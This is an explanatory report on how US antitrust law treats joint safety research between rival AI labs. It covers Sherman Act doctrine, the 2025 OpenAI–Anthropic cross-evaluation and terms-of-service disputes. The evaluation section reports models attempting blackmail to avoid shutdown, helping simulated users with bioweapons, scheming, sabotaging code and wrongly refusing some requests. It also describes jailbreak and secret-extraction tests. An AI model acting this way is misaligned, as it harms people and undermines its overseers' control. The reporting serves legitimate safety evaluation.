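# Joint safety research between competing AI labs under US antitrust law

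## What antitrust law asks about agreements between rivals

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete to build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier labs also have reasons to work together on safety. One lab's testers may find a fault that another's missed, and a dangerous behaviour in one model may turn up in the others. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. But US antitrust law, which protects competition between businesses, limits what rivals may agree to do together. Some agreements are illegal outright, and courts weigh the rest case by case.

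The labs worry about how antitrust law treats joint safety work. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes a 2024 submission in which Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination current law permits. Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks the prospect of antitrust action can deter labs from working together, even when their fear of breaking the law is unfounded.

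### An agreement and an unreasonable restraint

The central rule is Section 1 of the *Sherman Act* of 1890, which outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Judges read that phrase to mean "undue restraint", as the Supreme Court (2021) repeated in *NCAA v. Alston*, a case about limits on what colleges may give their athletes. A literal reading would cover almost any business contract, since every contract limits what someone may do. A plaintiff must therefore prove that the defendants agreed and that their agreement restrains trade unreasonably.

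In *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010), the Supreme Court kept these questions separate and considered first whether there was an agreement. It explained that joint action gets stricter treatment because it removes "independent centers of decisionmaking" from the market. A lab acting alone does not do this, so Section 1 does not apply if it decides by itself to shelve a model for a year, keep a method secret or spend half its budget on testing. Section 2 of the same act covers single firms, but only when they monopolize a market or threaten to.

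Two labs may also do the same thing at the same time without an agreement, for example if both delay a release because each has seen the same alarming test result. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel conduct alone is not enough to bring a lawsuit. The complaint must contain facts that suggest "a preceding agreement", a phrase the law firm Crowell & Moring quotes in *Supreme Court Decision Raises Standard for Pleading Conspiracy Cases Under Section 1*. The agreement does not have to be signed, because an "understanding or meeting of the minds" is sufficient under the Justice Department's manual, which Felstead cites.

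Rivals cannot avoid the rule by setting up a separate company either. The 32 football teams in *American Needle* licensed their logos through a corporation they had jointly formed. When it gave Reebok an exclusive licence for headwear, a rival hat maker sued. The teams argued that they were a single enterprise and could not conspire with themselves. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed because each team owned its own trademarks and had its own interest in selling them, so the corporation's licensing decisions were agreements among the teams. A joint safety institute that decided when its member labs could sell the models they separately own would closely resemble that corporation.

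### Per se rule, quick look and rule of reason

Under the per se rule, a small class of agreements is illegal once the agreement is proved. Competitors who fix prices, divide up customers or territories, or limit output break the law whatever their reasons. In *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018), the Supreme Court reserved the rule for restraints that "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output", which in practice means agreements between competitors. Felstead warns that if two labs promised each other not to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that both could afford more safety research, courts could treat the promise as price fixing.

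Judges are wary of adding to this class. The Supreme Court said in *Alston* that they wait until they have "considerable experience" with a type of restraint and can predict that it would be struck down in nearly every case. Courts have little experience with agreements on AI safety, which is a fair argument for keeping most of them out of the class.

Some other agreements need only a "quick look", which can favour either side. In a 1986 case about a joint venture of moving companies, the judges could end their analysis once they saw that the venture held at most about 6 percent of its market. Had those firms cut their output, competitors would have taken the business. A venture between the leading AI labs could hardly rely on that shortcut. In 1984, the Supreme Court used an abbreviated review to strike down the NCAA's limits on televised football. It declined to apply the per se rule because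 a sports league cannot exist without some agreement among its members.

Everything else, including most restrictions in joint ventures, goes to the rule of reason. A court looks at how much market power the parties have and at what the agreement actually does to competition. *American Express* sets out the usual order of proof:

1. The plaintiff must prove a substantial harm to competition. Direct proof means higher prices, lower output or worse quality. Indirect proof means market power plus some evidence that the restraint does damage.
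2. The defendants must then show a benefit to competition.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could reasonably have got the same benefit in a way that harmed competition less.

If business customers sued over a joint testing programme, they would have to show, for example, that it delayed the models or raised their prices. The labs might answer that the tests made the models more reliable. The customers could then reply that testing by an outside firm would have worked as well, with less contact between the rivals.

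Most plaintiffs fail at the first step, proving harm to competition. They did so in 809 of 897 rule-of-reason decisions since 1977, according to a brief by 65 professors that the Supreme Court cited in *Alston*. The government lost *American Express* at this step. It had evidence that the company's contract terms raised the fees merchants paid, but it had not proved harm across the whole market, including cardholders. The case gives labs only limited reassurance, because it concerned a contract between a card company and its merchants. The justices noted that they had sometimes found harm from agreements between direct competitors without precisely defining the market.

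*Alston* is one of the exceptions, a case the plaintiffs partly won. The trial judge upheld the colleges' caps on pay unrelated to education but struck down their caps on education-related benefits, such as tutoring and graduate scholarships, because the colleges could protect the appeal of amateur sport without capping those benefits. The Supreme Court affirmed that ruling. It added that the parties need not choose the least restrictive arrangement imaginable, since a skilled lawyer can always think of a less restrictive one. This should reassure anyone designing a joint project.

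A lab cannot win an antitrust case by arguing that competition in AI is too dangerous. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would produce dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court repeated the point in *Alston* and told defendants who want an exemption to ask Congress for one. A lab can still argue that joint testing makes for better or more trustworthy products, because courts consider product quality under the rule of reason.

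### Who can sue

Four kinds of plaintiff can enforce these rules. The table draws on the Sherman Act, the Clayton Act of 1914 (which provides for damages), and *The Federal Government*, a page in the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) guide to antitrust law.

| Who sues | What they can obtain |
|---|---|
| Justice Department | Criminal penalties: up to $100 million for a company; up to $1 million and ten years in prison for a person. Court orders to stop the conduct. Triple damages where the federal government itself lost money. |
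| Federal Trade Commission | Orders to stop the conduct, by settlement or after a hearing, and court injunctions. Civil penalties if a company violates an order. No criminal cases. |
| State attorneys general | Triple damages on behalf of the state's residents. Remedies under the state's own antitrust law. |
| Private businesses and individuals | Triple damages, costs and a reasonable attorney's fee. Court orders to stop the conduct. |

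The criminal fine can be higher than the table shows. An archived Department of Justice page gives an alternative maximum of twice the gain or loss that the violation caused. The department says its criminal cases concern price fixing, bid rigging and the division of markets, so researchers who test each other's models are unlikely to go to prison.

Private suits are the larger worry. Most antitrust cases are private, according to the FTC, and treble damages make them expensive to lose. A group of customers who prove a loss of $50 million collect $150 million, and the defendants pay their lawyers too. (For some research ventures a federal statute can reduce this to the actual loss.) Plaintiffs have four years to sue. A friendly administration in Washington offers only partial comfort, because federal forbearance binds neither private plaintiffs nor the states, as Felstead (2026) points out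 in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

### The forms of joint safety work

A research joint venture is an agreement between firms to carry out research together, whether or not they create a company for it. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists several forms that safety work between labs could take. These range from things that scientists in rival firms do all the time to an output restraint, which is an agreement to produce or release less, or later, than the parties otherwise would.

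Competing labs can exchange test methods or reports of safety incidents with little antitrust risk, provided the reports describe faults and leave out launch dates and prices. Cross-lab evaluation, in which one lab tests another's model with its own methods, also carries little risk if the model is already public, because the tester sees little that a paying customer could not. Testing an unreleased model is somewhat riskier because the tester learns what a rival is about to sell. Shared red-teaming, in which labs jointly search for ways to make a model behave harmfully so that its developer can fix them, carries roughly the same risk as testing an unreleased model. The risk may be a little higher because the two staffs work side by side and talk.

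Pooled compute is harder to classify because labs need computing power to build their products as well as to test them. Sharing chips and data centres would let smaller labs run safety tests they could not afford alone. But if the members of a pool stopped buying their own, or decided together how much each could use, they would be deciding how strongly each of them competes. A joint institute that only runs experiments and publishes them is doing ordinary research, but it becomes a means of restricting output if it gets a vote on which models its members may release. Common safety standards can range from a published test that anyone may use to a promise among labs to sell nothing that fails it. An agreement to pause development would be the most restrictive of these arrangements.

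Courts are usually lenient toward the research end of this range because joint research, unlike price-fixing, tends to add something to the market. The Supreme Court said in *Alston*, borrowing from a leading treatise, that joint ventures often let firms "do something more cheaply or better than they did it before". Research partners normally go on setting their own prices and release dates, and each can use what they learn together. According to a European Union regulation that Felstead quotes, the gains are most likely when the partners bring different skills or assets. Two labs with different models and different tests fit that description fairly well.

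Joint research can reduce competition. A joint programme may try only one approach where labs working separately would try several. A lab that knows its rivals will share every result has less reason to fund work on a better one. Staff who meet weekly to discuss tests can start discussing launches, a problem lawyers call spillover. Labs may also compete for customers on safety. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield 2021), a study of European law, calls responsible development "an essential competitive parameter" for AI companies. If this is right, a joint programme that lets every lab settle for the same level of safety deprives buyers of the benefits of that competition.

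A lawful project does not protect every term the partners attach to it. In *Alston*, the Supreme Court quoted the example that McDonald's franchises may coordinate the launch of a new hamburger, but this does not imply that they may agree on staff wages.

### Three cases

Suppose two labs publish a joint paper on how to detect deception in models. Their collaboration is an agreement, so Section 1 applies in principle. But a plaintiff would have no harm to prove, because each lab still chooses its own products and prices, and their competitors can read the paper. The outcome might change if the labs had also promised each other not to do separate work on the subject.

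If two labs test each other's unreleased models, the rule of reason applies. The likely benefit is that each lab can fix faults before release. The risk is that each could learn how good the other's next product is and when it will arrive, and adjust its own plans. Felstead expects more legal uncertainty here than with public models. Much would depend on details such as whether the testers report to the people who set prices and release dates. If those people were kept out of the exchange, a plaintiff would struggle to prove harm.

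In the last case, two labs agree that neither will release its model until both models pass a safety test. If only one passes, it stays off the market because the competitor's model failed. This is in form an agreement to limit output, and it could fall under the per se rule. The labs could argue for fuller review because courts lack experience with such agreements and, if an outside auditor ran the test, because the auditor was independent. They might also argue that the promise was a necessary part of a wider research project. Felstead finds a version in which each lab contracts separately with a common auditor "more defensible", but notes that one firm's failure would still hold back another firm's product. Either lab could have avoided the problem by independently deciding to withhold its own model until it passed.

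## What rival AI labs have tested and studied together

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and then published the results. OpenAI (2025) called it the first major cross-lab exercise in safety testing. The two companies have since worked, or tried to work, with each other and with Google, but much less is public about those efforts. Some of the evidence comes from a remark at a press briefing or from unnamed people who spoke to a reporter.

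### The 2025 exercise

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models that ran ChatGPT at the time. The labs had already released all six models to the public. OpenAI ran its tests through Anthropic's public API, which customers' software uses to send requests to a model.

Each lab also relaxed some safeguards for the other. These safeguards were outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and would have interrupted the tests. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, describes this as special access to versions with fewer safeguards. The testers therefore saw somewhat more than a paying customer would, but they did not see any future products.

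OpenAI used tests it had already built for its own models, with few changes. The table gives the main ones.

| Subject | What OpenAI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping secrets | Hid a password in the model's instructions, then tried to trick the model into revealing it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got the top score of 1.000. |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's refusals) | Asked 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | o3, o4-mini and both Claude models resisted most attempts. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave in more often. |
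| Hallucination (made-up facts) | Asked factual questions without letting the model search the web | The Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions. On questions about people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but also more wrong ones. |
| Scheming | Put the model in 13 simulated tasks that tempted it to cheat or lie, and ran each task 100 times | OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models. o3 and Sonnet 4 did best. |

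In one test, OpenAI asked for the most effective tactics for promoting racism "in the past". Both Claude models supplied a list, while o3 and o4-mini refused. A competitor's sales staff could use a finding like that. OpenAI also had an interest in Claude doing badly, but to its credit, its staff checked the automatic grader by hand and concluded that grading errors accounted for most of Claude's apparent deficit against o3 on jailbreaks.

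Anthropic looked for other problems, including whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with human misuse, and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong), according to its list quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. A summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describes the methods. Claude-based software agents held thousands of simulated conversations with the models. Another agent carried out 50 open-ended investigations of each model, each about 100 turns long. Anthropic's staff also wrote fictional scenarios in which a model had the chance to blackmail someone or leak documents.

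GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, bioweapons and terrorist attacks, often after little persuasion. Every model would attempt blackmail to stay in operation if the scenario gave it a clear opportunity and a strong motive. o3 wrongly refused in about 4% of extreme cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. But Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures. It was "not acutely concerned" about high-stakes sabotage or loss of control with any of the models, but remained somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except o3.

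These results do not reliably rank the models. OpenAI had developed nearly all of its scheming scenarios against its own smaller models. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the conversations, and its test software did not follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have put o3 and o4-mini at a disadvantage. Some of Anthropic's tests also required writing the opening of the model's answer, which OpenAI's API does not let outsiders do.

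Anthropic and OpenAI published their reports at the same time, as Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) noted, and OpenAI's report linked to Anthropic's. Customers and smaller developers could read about the faults on the same day as everyone else.

The scores are out of date. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 in early August 2025, before the reports came out, and by June 2026 the labs had reached GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

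The exercise was an agreement between competitors, so Section 1 applied, but a plaintiff would have struggled to show any harm. The labs exchanged test access and findings about products already on the market, and they published the findings. Neither lab is known to have promised to delay a model, share its plans or give up its own research. OpenAI launched its next flagship model between the tests and the publication, which suggests it had not agreed to hold back. The two companies also remained rivals. Soon after the exercise, Anthropic withdrew another OpenAI team's access to Claude, although Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, told Zeff that he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep theirs.

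### Joint papers and the Frontier Model Forum

Researchers from rival labs also write papers together. OpenAI's report mentions one by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs on catching a scheming model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In another project, members of Anthropic's fellowship programme and researchers at the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab generated over 300,000 scenarios that forced models to choose between competing principles. Anthropic reported on its research blog that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of these scenarios.

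Published papers like these carry little antitrust risk. The fellows hoped their study would help improve model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Each lab can rewrite its own specification after reading the same paper. If the labs agreed to adopt a common specification, they would be agreeing on a feature of their products, and a court would consider what customers lost as a result.

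The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023, is a more permanent arrangement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that these three labs had begun to share information through the forum about "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. The labs' terms of service forbid customers from copying their models this way, and the labs wanted to detect Chinese competitors who were doing it. Bloomberg relied on people familiar with the matter, and the labs had not announced the information sharing themselves.

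The shared information concerns customers and attacks, and no lab needs to show another an unreleased model. The purpose is partly commercial, though, since the labs are protecting their products from cheaper imitations. Warning each other about a method of copying is easy to defend, but agreeing on which customers to cut off would be riskier, because the labs would be deciding together whom to do business with. Bloomberg described only the sharing of information to detect copying, and each lab can act on a warning by itself.

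### The stress-testing deal that fell through

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a more formal version of the 2025 exercise, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. A brief on the story from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the terms. Early in 2026, the companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to run a series of tests for flaws or dangers in each other's models. Each company would get API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would promise not to keep the other's data.

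The deal reached the contract stage and then fell through "for unknown reasons", a phrase that *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes from a summary of the coverage. It was still off in late September 2026. The whole account comes from unnamed sources, and the part about the collapse is at least third-hand.

If the terms were as reported, the deal would have carried about as much antitrust risk as the 2025 tests. A signed contract makes an agreement easier to prove, but nobody disputes that the 2025 tests also involved an agreement. The ban on keeping data would have reduced the risk by limiting what a tester could take back to colleagues who build competing products. None of the reported terms restricted what either lab could release. The reports don't cover whether the labs would have published the results, which matters because if they had kept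 them private, each would have known the other's weaknesses while customers and smaller rivals did not.

Ehsan, who writes for investors, suggests why such a deal might fail. Testers learn where a rival's model breaks, and they could use its answers for distillation. If a lab releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing, anyone who later sues over harm could also use the warning as evidence. Elon Musk, who had suggested similar cross-testing, said the liability in that case "would be enormous". These are sensible guesses, but Ehsan has no inside knowledge of what the lawyers thought.

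Ehsan also worries that two dominant labs certifying each other's models could make it harder for newcomers to enter the market without making anyone much safer. A smaller developer might have a real complaint if large customers began to require a certificate that only its biggest competitors could give.

### The talks with Google DeepMind

On September 15, 2026, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said at a briefing in Washington that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. He saw no need for an antitrust waiver and pointed to the airline industry, where competitors have long helped each other on safety. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to the Bloomberg story that Claims Journal reprinted as *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

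Lehane's remarks leave most of an antitrust lawyer's questions unanswered, including whether the three companies exchanged test results, discussed unreleased models or made any commitments to each other. By the autumn, the talks had produced at least one concrete plan, for an industry standards body. The three labs had been discussing it since before mid-September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. They hoped to launch it without government oversight by early 2027 at the latest, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

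Three days before the briefing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that urged restraint in developing the most advanced systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Musk quickly supported it. Amodei asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety, as Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*.

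Amodei also wrote that coordinating on the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that both remarks appeared in a lawsuit within days. Four consumers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI agreed to slow AI down, basing their complaint on the companies' public statements.

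Amodei and Lehane do not necessarily disagree about the law, because Lehane was speaking about safety in general and Amodei about the pace of development. Companies can usually test models and share findings without special permission, but an agreement to develop more slowly is an output restraint. The problem is that the same people may discuss both within a few weeks.

Under *Twombly*, the consumers need facts that suggest an actual agreement, and several executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of one. Weeks of private talks among three of the four defendants would help the consumers somewhat by showing that the companies had the opportunity to agree. Labs therefore have good reason to record what their safety researchers meet to discuss and to leave release schedules off the agenda.

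Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information on three subjects: AI systems that escape human control, the danger of cyber or biological attacks, and Chinese companies' efforts to extract data. The third subject would probably cover much of what the Forum's members reportedly share about copying. As Bloomberg described it, the exemption covers sharing information, so it would not obviously protect an agreement on pace. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the proposal had gone into the annual defence bill. In mid-September Bloomberg said any AI proposal had a slim chance of passing before the end of the year.

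### The cryptography statement

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. Both companies also moved up to the first half of 2027 their own switch to newer US encryption standards, which the weaknesses do not affect.

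Both companies have confirmed these facts, unlike most of what the press reported about their earlier dealings. Each lab made its discovery separately while testing unreleased models, so the announcement is no evidence that either let the other test its unreleased models. The labs must have exchanged enough information to write a joint statement, but how much of the mathematics they shared is not public.

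The antitrust risk looks small. The two companies don't compete to sell these discoveries, and customers gain little from a faster release of instructions for breaking encryption. The labs also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks, which each can do independently. If they had agreed not to sell any model with strong mathematical abilities, they would have restricted their output, and the security reason would not automatically have made the agreement lawful.

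### Why the labs tested only released models

Antitrust caution could explain why the 2025 exercise left out unreleased models, though the evidence for other explanations is stronger. Felstead notes that tests of unreleased models carry more legal uncertainty, and Anthropic had already asked regulators for guidance on safety coordination by the time of the exercise.

Some of the limits were practical and unrelated to antitrust law. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic left out o3-pro, which OpenAI had already released, because of an API compatibility problem. An unfinished model would probably have caused more technical trouble, and OpenAI described the exercise as a pilot.

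Secrecy probably mattered more than antitrust law. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, because they feared the findings could reveal trade secrets. Those evaluators do not sell competing models, so fear of colluding with competitors cannot explain the labs' caution. A lab that worries about what an outside evaluator might publish has more reason to worry about a rival's engineers testing its next product. The abandoned 2026 deal's promise not to keep data also fits this explanation.

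Security is a weaker explanation for 2025, mainly because the best evidence comes from a year later. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after announcing them, to comply with an order barring foreign nationals from using them. A rival could not have included its foreign staff in a test team under such an order, which would make tests of unreleased models harder to arrange now.

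Lehane's view that safety work needs no waiver is also evidence against the antitrust explanation, but it is weak evidence because a policy chief in the middle of such talks would be unlikely to say otherwise. The labs' lawyers may still have raised the issue in 2025 and found that the labs had already decided to keep their unreleased models secret. If Congress passes the Banks–Schiff exemption and the labs still keep those models from each other, it will be harder to blame antitrust law.

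## Access to a competitor's model under terms of service

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release copies of their leading models, so a rival can use one only as a customer or by special arrangement. Customers must accept terms of service that forbid much of what safety testers do. A competitor probably complies with those terms if it asks Claude ordinary questions and scores the answers, but it may breach them if it tries to trick Claude into explaining how to build a bomb. The seller can respond to a breach by closing the account or suing for breach of contract. A lab that wants to test a rival's model thoroughly therefore needs the rival's permission.

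### What the terms forbid

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover businesses that use its API. The copy on its website on November 23, 2026 has no date, but *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, gives June 17, 2025 as the effective date. OpenAI has a similar contract, the Services Agreement. The table quotes the version that was in force during the 2025 tests, which took effect on May 31, 2025, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement*, a post on the company's forum. ConductAtlas (2026) lists a later update to the agreement, effective January 1, 2026. The Google column comes from Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), effective March 23, 2026.

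| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building competitors | Customers may not use the service "to build a competing product or service" or train competing models. | Customers may not use the model's answers to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. | Customers may not use the service "to develop models that compete with the Services". |
| Copying the model | No reverse engineering or duplication | No reverse engineering, including "model extraction or stealing attacks" | No attempts to extract or replicate the model |
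| Getting round safeguards | No clause in the main terms, but customers must also follow a separate usage policy | Customers may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". | Customers may not try to bypass the safety features. |

None of the three documents bans benchmarking, and none has a general exception for safety research. Anthropic's clause on competing products ends with "except as expressly approved by Anthropic", but the wording leaves it unclear whether this exception covers the whole clause or only resale. OpenAI lets customers train models that sort data if they keep those models in-house. A tester could use this exception to build a tool that grades a rival's answers as safe or unsafe, but it does not permit jailbreaks. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* comes closest to a research exception, since Google "may make exceptions" on scientific grounds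 at its own discretion.

OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* welcomes research publications about its API and asks researchers to report any security problems they find. But the Services Agreement takes precedence if the two conflict, so the ban on bypassing safeguards still applies. Applicants to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program*, which gives free API credits, must also follow the company's usual policies. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) argues that such rules, and the way companies enforce them, deter independent safety testing. It proposes that companies promise not to punish researchers who test in good faith.

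Some sellers also restrict what customers may publish. Software lawyers call a ban on publishing test results without the seller's consent a DeWitt clause, after a computer scientist whose benchmarks had embarrassed the database company Oracle. An undated forum post, *DeWitt Clause*, quotes one from Google's terms for its Spanner database. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* go further for some early versions of AI products by barring customers from showing the output to any third party without Google's permission. Google exempts a list of models that includes Gemini 3 Flash. A rival could run a safety test on a preview model that is not on the list, but would need Google's permission to publish the output that proved a fault.

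### The August 2025 dispute

Between the 2025 tests and the publication of their results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Crouse's *Claude API Controversy* (2025) dates the announcement to August 1. WIRED broke the story. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with its own models. The comparisons covered coding, creative writing and answers to prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation. Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty said OpenAI's technical staff had also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before the launch of GPT-5, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service".

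OpenAI's chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, replied that testing other companies' systems was "industry standard" and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic pulls OpenAI's access to Claude* quotes a promise from Anthropic's Nulty that OpenAI would keep "API access for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations". But Anthropic did not explain how this would work, and The Decoder said it was unclear whether OpenAI would still qualify. The two labs published their joint results later that month, as Engadget noted, so the dispute did not end their cooperation.

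Both companies' positions had some merit. If OpenAI's engineers used Claude Code to write software for GPT-5, they were building a competing product with Claude. The comparisons are harder to classify, because a lab that finds its model handles questions about self-harm worse than Claude does will try to improve it, which also makes the product better. Anthropic could read its clause broadly enough to forbid almost any useful test by a rival. Nulty's promise suggests that it does not, but a press statement is a weak basis for a testing programme.

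Anthropic had other reasons to keep Claude from OpenAI. In June 2025, it withdrew most of Windsurf's access to Claude when OpenAI was reportedly planning to buy the coding tool. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, cited a shortage of computing power but also said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". In an antitrust case, OpenAI could quote that remark as evidence that Anthropic wanted to hold back a competitor.

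### When one lab refuses

The remark would probably not be enough to win the case, because a company acting alone may usually choose its customers and turn competitors away. Only Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolization, could apply to that choice.

Antitrust law seldom requires even monopolists to help their rivals. The main exception is *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth for years. It ended the arrangement and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company, which had given up profitable sales and offered no convincing business reason for doing so.

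The Supreme Court confined that exception in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T complained that Verizon gave competitors poor access to its local network, which a telecommunications statute required it to share. The justices rejected the antitrust claim and placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability under Section 2. They also warned that making competitors negotiate could encourage collusion.

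OpenAI could argue that it was in the same position as the owner of the fourth mountain in *Aspen Skiing*, since Anthropic stopped selling it something that other customers could still buy. But it would first have to prove that Anthropic had monopoly power, which is difficult because OpenAI and Google sell competing models. Anthropic could also cite OpenAI's alleged breach of contract. Antitrust law will therefore rarely force a lab to give a rival's testers access to its model, even if the tests would be useful.

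OpenAI might instead challenge the ban on building competing products. The ban is part of a contract, so Section 1 applies to it. But courts apply the rule of reason to restrictions that a seller places on its customers, so OpenAI would have to prove that the ban harms competition in the whole market. Similar bans at the three labs would not prove that the labs had agreed on them, because each lab has its own reason to stop customers from copying its model.

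### When labs grant or deny access together

Courts would normally apply the rule of reason to an agreement between two labs to test each other's models. A lab that gives one competitor access is not obliged to give it to all of them. The antitrust risk rises if the two labs agree to deny access to everyone else.

If three labs agree not to sell API access to a new developer whose safety work they consider poor, lawyers call the agreement a group boycott. This is the riskiest way to refuse access, because the developer can sue under Section 1 without proving that any of the three has a monopoly. The developer also has an obvious injury and a strong motive to seek treble damages. Courts may apply the per se rule if the boycotting companies have market power or control something their competitors need, and the leading labs might meet either condition.

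A good reason for a boycott may not make it lawful. In the 1930s, American dress designers agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) that their boycott was unlawful, and would have been even if the copying was itself a legal wrong. Labs that shared a blacklist of companies suspected of distilling their models would be doing much the same thing. They would also find it hard to defend a boycott by arguing that the excluded company's products are dangerous, because the Court rejected a public safety defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

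### Writing a reciprocal access agreement

Two labs that want to test each other's models have to decide how much access to give. *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), which collects AI companies' answers to questions from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, includes a question that lists the main levels. The lowest is the standard API with its normal filters. The next is the API with the safety filters switched off, which is roughly what the 2025 testers had. A "helpful-only" model also lacks the training to refuse harmful requests. At the deepest levels, testers can retrain the model or read and change its internal values. They can find more faults this way, but they also learn more about how a competitor builds its products, so the restrictions in the contract matter more.

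A lab that gives a competitor access to its model can start by limiting the purpose of that access. In December 2024, OpenAI offered outside researchers access to forthcoming models, including o3-mini, "only for safety research purposes" (*Early Access Terms*, 2024). Two labs could use the same words and add a list of permitted tests, including the jailbreaks that their ordinary terms forbid. This would protect each lab from the kind of use that Anthropic complained about in August 2025. The limit should leave the tester free to fix its own model if it has the same fault it found in the other lab's. If the labs also promised to stay out of each other's product areas, they would be dividing the market, even if they called the promise a purpose limit.

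Rate limits cap the number of requests a tester can send in a given time. They protect the owner's computing capacity and make distillation harder, because copying a model usually takes a very large number of answers. The cap must still be high enough for real tests, some of which took more than 1,000 runs per model in 2025. A cap on testers does little harm to competition, but the labs should not discuss limits for paying customers, because an agreement on how much each lab sells would be an output restraint.

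Logging lets the owner check that the tester keeps to the agreed purpose. Google already records paying customers' prompts and the model's responses for a limited time to detect misuse, and OpenAI reserved the right to review what its early-access researchers typed. But a rival's prompts can reveal its plans. A lab that spends a week testing how Claude handles medical records may be about to launch a medical product. The labs could reduce this risk by letting only security staff read the logs and deleting them after a fixed period.

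Rules on keeping the model's answers need more thought than they seem to have received in the abandoned 2026 deal. Anthropic's and OpenAI's ordinary terms both let customers own what the model produces, so a tester can keep everything unless it promises otherwise. Deleting the answers protects the model's owner against later copying. But if the tester deletes them before anyone has checked its findings, the owner can dispute those findings and nobody can settle the matter. It would be better for the tester's safety team to keep a locked copy for a year or so, out of reach of the people who train models.

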